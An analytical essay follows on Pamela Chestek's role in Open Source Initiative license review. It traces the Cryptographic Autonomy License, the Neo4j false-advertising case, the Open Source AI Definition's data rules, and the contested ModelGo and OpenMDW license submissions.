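By February 2020, the list had received more than 350 emails about the license in five months. In *For approval*, Chestek (2020) sent the board the committee's recommendation to approve the license, with an answer to each objection. Some critics complained that a software license should not regulate data. The committee replied that the condition applied only where missing data would stop somebody from using the software elsewhere, and compared it to a rule in version 3 of the GPL against devices that block modified software. Others found the condition too burdensome, and the committee replied that every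 open-source license takes some work to follow. Some critics feared that companies would use the CAL's strict terms to sell exemptions from it. The committee answered that companies had done this with other copyleft licenses for more than a decade.

The comparison with the GPL is fair as to purpose, since both rules stop a supplier from making the user's freedom worthless in practice. But the GPL rule concerns information needed to install the software, while the CAL condition covers records in which the software's author never had any rights. The reply about interfaces was stronger, because the final version claimed only as much as each country's copyright law allowed, while the first had gone further. The committee also wrote that the copyleft condition was conceptually no broader than those in some other approved licenses for networked software. It did not name those licenses, and in its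 2019 rationale it had described the CAL's trigger as new.

According to the Open Source Initiative's *February 2020 License-Review Summary* (2020), some participants were still unconvinced and warned that the license could force people to hand over private data or keys. One participant asked whether a user of a voice-recognition service could demand everyone's recordings. Supporters answered that users could get only their own, and that nobody had to disclose data to a person without a legal right to it.

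The board voted on February 14. Chestek moved the motion to approve and Hashman seconded it, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Friday, February 14, 2020* (2020). Eight directors voted in favor, none voted against and one, whom the minutes do not name, abstained. Chestek also led the committee and sent its reasons to the board. The reasons were the committee's, and the 2019 rationale did not identify which members had doubted the data condition.

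The *National Law Review* called the license controversial in *Controversial New Open Source License for Decentralized Apps* (2020), and people were still arguing about it four years later. In the comments on Brockmeier's *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024), one reader called the CAL a proprietary license that could now "masquerade" as open source. Others read the text and found no problem. Another commenter summarized an objection by Bruce Perens, a founder of OSI, who thought Holo could have had participants in its network sign a contract about data instead. A contract would bind only the people who signed it, while a license condition would also cover somebody who took the code and started a separate service.

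### Bespoke licenses and open washing

At a public question session with OSI's board in October 2024, which Brockmeier reported on, an audience member asked about companies that write their own licenses, with limits on a customer's revenue or number of users, and present them as open source. He had to evaluate each of these licenses. Chestek said that such "bespoke" licenses defeat the purpose of the Open Source Definition, which is to let people adopt software without friction because they already know they have all the rights they need. She accused the companies of "free-riding on the concept of open source" to extract value without building a community.

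Her own 2025 talk complicates this argument. She said that modern programs can contain thousands of components, each with a notice to reproduce, and that tracking them all by hand is nearly impossible. Adopting approved licenses therefore also takes work, though a company at least knows that none of them will limit its revenue. She also cited a survey in which the main reason for using open source changed from functionality in 2023 to having no license fee in 2025. A small company that cares mostly about price may be content with a custom license that charges only large customers.

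Asked how to stop open washing, Chestek said that it was probably as old as open source itself and that "communal shaming" was probably the most powerful remedy. OSI usually learns of a case from the community and comments publicly if that seems appropriate. Shaming can work on a company that needs developers' goodwill, but it is less effective against one that sells mainly to corporate purchasing departments.

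Courts can enforce an open-source license against someone who violates it. In the 2025 talk, Chestek described a suit against the television maker Vizio by the Software Freedom Conservancy, her client in the address dispute. The Conservancy sued as a buyer of Vizio televisions and asked only for the source code of the GPL programs inside them. Copyright holders have usually been the ones to enforce such licenses, and she said a win could greatly expand who may do so. But a company that misdescribes its own license has not violated anyone else's license, so a case against it would have to rest on something like false advertising.

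### Neo4j v. PureThink

OSI thought that a court had provided this remedy in a dispute over Neo4j, a database program. In May 2018 its maker released a version of the paid "Enterprise Edition" under the Affero General Public License (AGPL), a copyleft license for networked software. It added the Commons Clause, which restricts selling. Both sides in the later lawsuit accepted that this combination was not a free license.

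John Mark Suhy, a former business partner of Neo4j, and his company PureThink promoted a version called ONgDB without the Commons Clause and advertised it as "100% open source". They relied on section 7 of the AGPL, which lets recipients remove a "further restriction" that a program's notice adds to the AGPL.

Judge Edward Davila of the federal court in Northern California rejected this defense in May 2021, in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2021). He read the AGPL as barring people who receive a program, but not its copyright owner, from adding restrictions. Suhy therefore had no right to remove the Commons Clause, and it was false to advertise ONgDB as a free and open-source version of the Enterprise Edition. The false claim mattered because customers were choosing between a free product and a paid one. Davila issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary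 order to stop making the claims while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the injunction in *Neo4j, Inc. v. Purethink, LLC* (2022), a ruling that is not binding precedent.

OSI responded with two posts in its own name. In *Court affirms it’s false advertising to claim software is Open Source when it’s not*, OSI welcomed the ruling as confirmation that "open source" is a term of art for software under a particular kind of license. In *User beware*, it criticized the decision about the Commons Clause. The AGPL's drafters had intended to let users remove restrictions added by copyright owners themselves, and had said so in writing at the time. OSI saw the result as a reason to review licenses rigorously, since a court may read even a skilled drafter's text in an unexpected way.

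Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licensing, criticized the first post in *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink*. He pointed out that neither court mentioned OSI or defined "open source". The parties had agreed that the truth of the advertising depended on whether Suhy could remove the Commons Clause, so the courts decided only that question. Davila's account of the facts even described the version with the Commons Clause as available under an open-source license.

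Mitchell has the better reading. OSI conceded in its post that the advertisements would have been true if Suhy had been allowed to use the AGPL alone. The case shows that a company can be liable for advertising software as open source when it has no right to license it that way. But it gives OSI little help against open washing, because the winner was the company that had added a non-free term to an open-source license.

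The Software Freedom Conservancy was more worried about the license ruling than about the advertising. In *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, Kühn (2022) stressed that the appeals court had reviewed only a temporary order, which such courts rarely disturb. He had helped draft the AGPL and recalled that section 7 was aimed at precisely what Neo4j had done. He also argued that other provisions already protect users from restrictions added by later distributors, so the right to remove restrictions would mean little if it did not cover those imposed by the original owner. He added that Neo4j could have written its own license using parts of the AGPL but chose to keep the whole text, including the permission to remove extra terms.

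This argument did not persuade Davila. His October 2023 ruling, the Northern District of California's *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (2023), granted Neo4j a further partial judgment and excluded Kühn's expert testimony. The case then returned to the Ninth Circuit, where the Software Freedom Conservancy filed a brief in January 2025 defending the right to remove added restrictions. The Free Software Foundation (2025), which publishes the AGPL, announced its own brief in March. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026), the same clause has since come up in a dispute about "badgeware", the subject of Chestek's 2014 talk.

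## How license review led to AI models

Chestek came to AI licensing as a director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The Open Source Definition requires a program's source code in the form programmers would prefer to modify, but nobody had a clear answer for what that form was in an AI system. OSI asked AI developers, researchers and users to help it answer that question, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The result was the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

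In September 2024 the board chose new members for the committee that would maintain the definition. It named Sayeed Choudhury as chair, and Chestek and Carlo Piana as the board's representatives. Chestek seconded the motion, according to Open Source Initiative minutes.

The board adopted version 1.0 on October 27, 2024, at a meeting in Raleigh. Piana moved the resolution and Tracy Hinds seconded it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) minutes then read "All others approve". Chestek was one of the nine directors present and the minutes mention no abstention, so she voted in favor. The board thanked Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, and Mer Joyce, who had facilitated the drafting. Chestek's vote and committee seat are documented, but no role in drafting the text is.

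### Why a software license fits a model badly

A program is mostly text that people wrote, but code is only one part of an AI model. Developers run the code on training data, which may include millions of documents or images that belong to other people. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The training software, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs.

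Copyright protects what people create, so it may not protect a model's weights. OSI takes no position on this and expects the courts to settle it. If nobody owns the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and ignoring the license's conditions wouldn't infringe copyright. The publisher might still have a contract claim against someone who accepted the terms, but probably not against a stranger who got a copy elsewhere. The lack of copyright would make little difference to a permissive license, but it could undo a copyleft condition or a ban on harmful uses.

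LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, describes model weights as data rather than code and considers it legally ambiguous to put them under a software license. Training data raises other problems because some countries recognize a separate right in databases. Software licenses also don't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The developer might not copy any code or weights, so it is unclear whether the existing model's license applies to the new one.

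### What OSAID asks for

Under the definition, published by the Open Source Initiative, people must be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible in practice, the developer has to release:

- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data, under OSI-approved licenses;
- the weights and other parameters, under "OSI-approved terms";
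- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The drafters used the word "terms" for the weights, rather than "license", because a license might be the wrong legal tool. The developer must still state explicitly that the weights are free for everyone. The same three requirements apply to anyone who releases only a model, or only weights, and calls that open source.

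The rule on data caused most of the argument. A developer must describe all the data, including any that it can't share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labeled and filtered. It must also list the data that is publicly available or for sale, and where to get it. It does not always have to supply the data. The definition itself requires only a list, but the Open Source Initiative's answers also require developers to share any data that others may lawfully copy and pass on.

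OSI defends the exception with an example from medicine. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them. Another hospital could use a good description of the data to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. OSI argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

Critics thought OSI had conceded too much. Kühn (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that software freedom advocates had feared this moment for decades. At the board's public question session on October 29, 2024, the vice chair, Thierry Carrez, said that only a handful of companies and governments could afford to rebuild a model anyway. A reader of Brockmeier's report replied that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that small models are the ones that help people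 understand how the technology works.

The exception covers much more than medicine, though the medical example is convincing. For a model trained on web pages, the obstacle to releasing the data is more often the developer's legal risk than anyone's privacy. A programmer who wants to check whether a model learned from a particular file needs the data, or at least a very exact list of its contents.

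Chestek answered at the same session, two days after the vote. She said that "nobody disagrees about the principles" but that people disagreed about the implementation. OSI had taken a position, she said, and the implementation was the part "that we know is going to change". She hoped everyone would come together once the industry was more stable, and called it a "wild experience" to do this work at the peak of a hype cycle while governments were regulating the industry.

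I doubt this would satisfy someone who regards training data as a model's source code, because access to source code is a principle of open source. But she was right that the debate would continue. In November 2026, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

### Three releases

In her October 2025 conference talk, Chestek said that open licenses are necessary but not sufficient for open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative's account summarizes the talk in her voice, so the exact wording may not be hers.

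A company that publishes only a model's weights under Apache 2.0, a license OSI approved long ago, lets users run the model, adjust it and sell the result. But the model does not meet OSAID, because users can't see how it was made without the training code and information about the training data. The French company Mistral released Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0, and the model failed when volunteers tested the definition on existing systems. The summary of Chestek's talk describes such releases as lacking "the training data or code", which is slightly too strict, because OSAID accepts information about the data instead of the data itself.

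Some model weights are released under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which restricts how people may use them. The license for BLOOM, a large multilingual model, forbids using it to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether someone will commit a crime, among other things. These field-of-use restrictions break both the Open Source Definition and OSAID, which requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose. Releasing more information about the data would not fix this, but OSI thought BLOOM would probably pass under a different license. RAILs are common, and by January 2024 they covered about 41,700 repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

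The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarizes a webinar where speakers including Daniel McDuff and Danish Contractor discussed why the licenses exist. Researchers were releasing AI without much thought for its misuse, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, had shown what could happen. The licenses were the field's attempt to regulate itself. Some people wanted to keep the restrictions but call the result "responsible source".

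Chestek answered in 2025 that such licenses are well-intentioned but violate the Open Source Definition and risk shifting liability to users. Violating the definition means they shouldn't be called open source, but it doesn't show that the restrictions are a bad idea, and anyone content with the name "responsible source" could accept that point. The liability risk is a reason to object to the restrictions themselves, although the summary does not explain it. Presumably she meant that users have to judge for themselves whether a use is forbidden, and that the publisher can point to the ban if something goes wrong. Many people would accept that burden if the bans prevented real harm, but it is doubtful that they do if copyright doesn't cover the weights.

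The third release is Llama, from Meta. Meta (2024) told a US government agency that its "commercial license" prohibits a range of harmful uses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 also forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. Any one of these terms is enough to disqualify a license as open source.

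Chestek said in October 2024 that if a system has a commercial limitation, "that's just not open source", and there is no need to ask what the company disclosed about its data. The 2025 summary is less accurate. It cites Llama as an example of licenses that bring back "non-commercial clauses", but most companies may use Llama 2 and its successors commercially. Llama is still not open source, because its license discriminates against some users and some uses.

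OSAID gives all three releases the same result, although the first leaves users with far more freedom than the third, which is the case for measuring openness by degrees. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* describes one such scheme, the Model Openness Framework, which has three tiers. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that G7 ministers called for a shared language about AI openness in June 2026. A scale is more informative than a single label, but it can't offer the frictionless adoption that Chestek wants from approved licenses unless its tiers also distinguish between licenses.

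### ModelGo and the question of output

OSI began to receive licenses written for AI models as Chestek was leaving. In February 2025, Moming Duan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, submitted the ModelGo licenses. Chestek commented on later drafts as an ordinary participant.

ModelGo Zero lets people do almost anything with a model, and ModelGo Attribution also requires them to keep the license and credit the source. Duan argued that developers had no good general-purpose license. Software licenses don't define terms such as "model" or "output", RAIL licenses don't meet the Open Source Definition, nobody but Meta can use the Llama license, and Creative Commons licenses grant no patent rights. In December 2025 Duan changed the text so that a distilled model would no longer count as a derivative of the original. The Open Source Initiative's *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025)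 calls ModelGo the first "serious" open-source AI license OSI had received.

That month Chestek objected that the draft mentioned the model's output only once, in the clause limiting the publisher's liability. She wrote that a software license has nothing to do with a program's output unless that output is a derivative work. Mentioning output only in that clause might suggest that the license had not granted the right to create it. She also thought the clause would protect publishers very little, because it could work only against the person who generated the output, and not against copyright owners, prosecutors, or the family of someone whom a model's output had encouraged to harm themselves. She would not have rejected the license for this.

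Duan replied in May 2026 that AI agents now write code and run it automatically, so the risk from output had become real. The example is good because the person harmed would often be the one running the agent, and Chestek had accepted that the clause might help against that person. It does not address her worry about what the wording implies.

The review was slow. The Open Source Initiative board's January 2026 minutes list the licenses as still in discussion, and in July Duan asked for an answer, even a rejection, "rather than continued silence". In late August, Smith replied for the License Committee that the many comments and revisions were part of the reason for the delay (Smith, 2026, *ModelGo Zero License (MG0-2.0) AND ModelGo Attribution License (MG-BY-2.0)*). Eighteen months after the first submission, the board had not decided, and Smith had put the licenses on the agenda for September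 24, 2026.

### OpenMDW and developers who sue

The Linux Foundation wanted one license for everything in a model release. It published version 1.1 of OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) on May 28, 2026, and the chipmaker NVIDIA adopted it for several families of models, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Michael Dolan, a senior vice president at the foundation, sent the license to OSI in August. He explained that researchers had found it complicated to choose separate licenses for code, weights, data and documentation.

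OpenMDW grants every copyright, patent, database and trade secret right that the publisher has in the materials. Users only have to keep the license and notices when they pass the materials on, and there are no restrictions on output. This avoids the uncertainty over which of these rights cover model weights, because the user has permission under all of them.

Chestek objected to a clause in OpenMDW-1.1 under which anyone who sues over a patent or a copyright in the materials loses all rights under the license, unless the other side sued first. OpenMDW-1.0 had covered only patents. Under Apache 2.0, someone who claims in court that the software infringes a patent loses only the patent license. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, raised the problem on the day of the submission. An open-source developer who believed that a model had copied their code would have to give up the model, and any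 code released with it, to go to court.

Chestek gave an example that didn't involve AI. A company includes an MIT-licensed package in an OpenMDW release and breaks the package's license terms. If the package's author also uses the release and sues, the author loses the right to use it. On August 23, Chestek came out against version 1.1. She argued that copyright infringement requires copying, so the company has acted deliberately, while the author has done nothing wrong. She thought this result was "antithetical to open source principles" in any license, for AI or not.

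She also wrote, wrongly, that the author could not bring a claim at all. Dolan pointed out that the author can sue and win every remedy, but can't keep using the model in the meantime. A developer who says a model is unlawful has little reason to want it, and has plenty of other models to choose from. Dolan compared the clause to the lesson of the SCO Group, which sued over Linux while still distributing it.

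Chestek apologized for the error and made a different argument. If every open model used this license, she wrote, developers who wanted to keep their claims would have to choose a proprietary model or do without AI. She argued that a license fails open source when it pushes people toward proprietary products. She added that a court can examine whether a particular plaintiff is behaving unfairly, while the clause treats all plaintiffs alike.

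The new argument depends on the license becoming nearly universal, and Dolan's point about alternatives is a good answer for now. But Dolan was too quick to assume that a wronged developer would give up nothing of value. Fontana noted that one set of "Model Materials" can contain several models and their documentation, so a developer who sues over one model might lose the rest.

Dolan also cited precedents, including the Cryptographic Autonomy License, which Chestek had recommended to the board in 2020. According to Dolan, that license ends all permissions when a user sues any recipient. Chestek dismissed the precedents as "edge-case licenses". She argued that OSI should refuse a license with harmful effects even if it meets the letter of the Open Source Definition. She recalled that the committee had added several such grounds for refusal while she was chair, including terms that favor the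 licensor.

OSI's written rules do allow this, but submitters can't know in advance what will count as harmful, and the reform she had led was meant to make decisions more predictable. Luis Villa, another lawyer on the list, complained in the thread with Dolan that OSI had never defined the "software freedom" it was supposed to protect. The clause also doesn't fit the ground about favoring the licensor very well, since it protects anyone a user might sue. In practice, though, the companies most likely to need it are those that trained models on other people's work.

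Chestek's other objection was to a paragraph making users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. No user could do that for training data the publisher hadn't disclosed, so if a court read the paragraph as a duty, the publisher could end almost anyone's license. Dolan said it only allocated risk. Chestek argued, citing a manual on contract drafting, that the phrase was ambiguous, and suggested "It is recommended that you" instead. Dolan conceded that the criticism was probably fair but preferred to explain the meaning in an FAQ, because models already released would keep the old text. Chestek was open to version 1.0 if the Linux Foundation fixed the paragraph, and later said she would defer to others if they found it acceptable. This objection was stronger than her first, because the fix was easy and a court might never look at the FAQ.

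The underlying question was whether companies may train models on open-source code without following its licenses. On August 25, Chestek wrote that she took no position on whether everything in a training set needs a license. But she thought it mattered that every line of open-source code was probably already in every large language model, and that many developers considered this unlawful. Dolan had said that an NVIDIA license inspired the new clause. NVIDIA was a defendant in eight lawsuits over its models, and Chestek assumed that the lawsuits were the motive.

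On August 31, Chestek summarized the court decisions so far. A German court had held that training infringed copyright. A British court had not decided the question because the training took place elsewhere. One American court had found fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, and another had done so only because the plaintiff had no evidence of harm to the market. All these rulings came from trial courts, and an American appeal about open-source code was still pending. She thought courts might well eventually require lawful access to training material and compliance with its licenses, and asked whether the copyright clause would still seem reasonable then. This is her best argument against the license, because OSI can't easily withdraw an approval once developers have relied on it.
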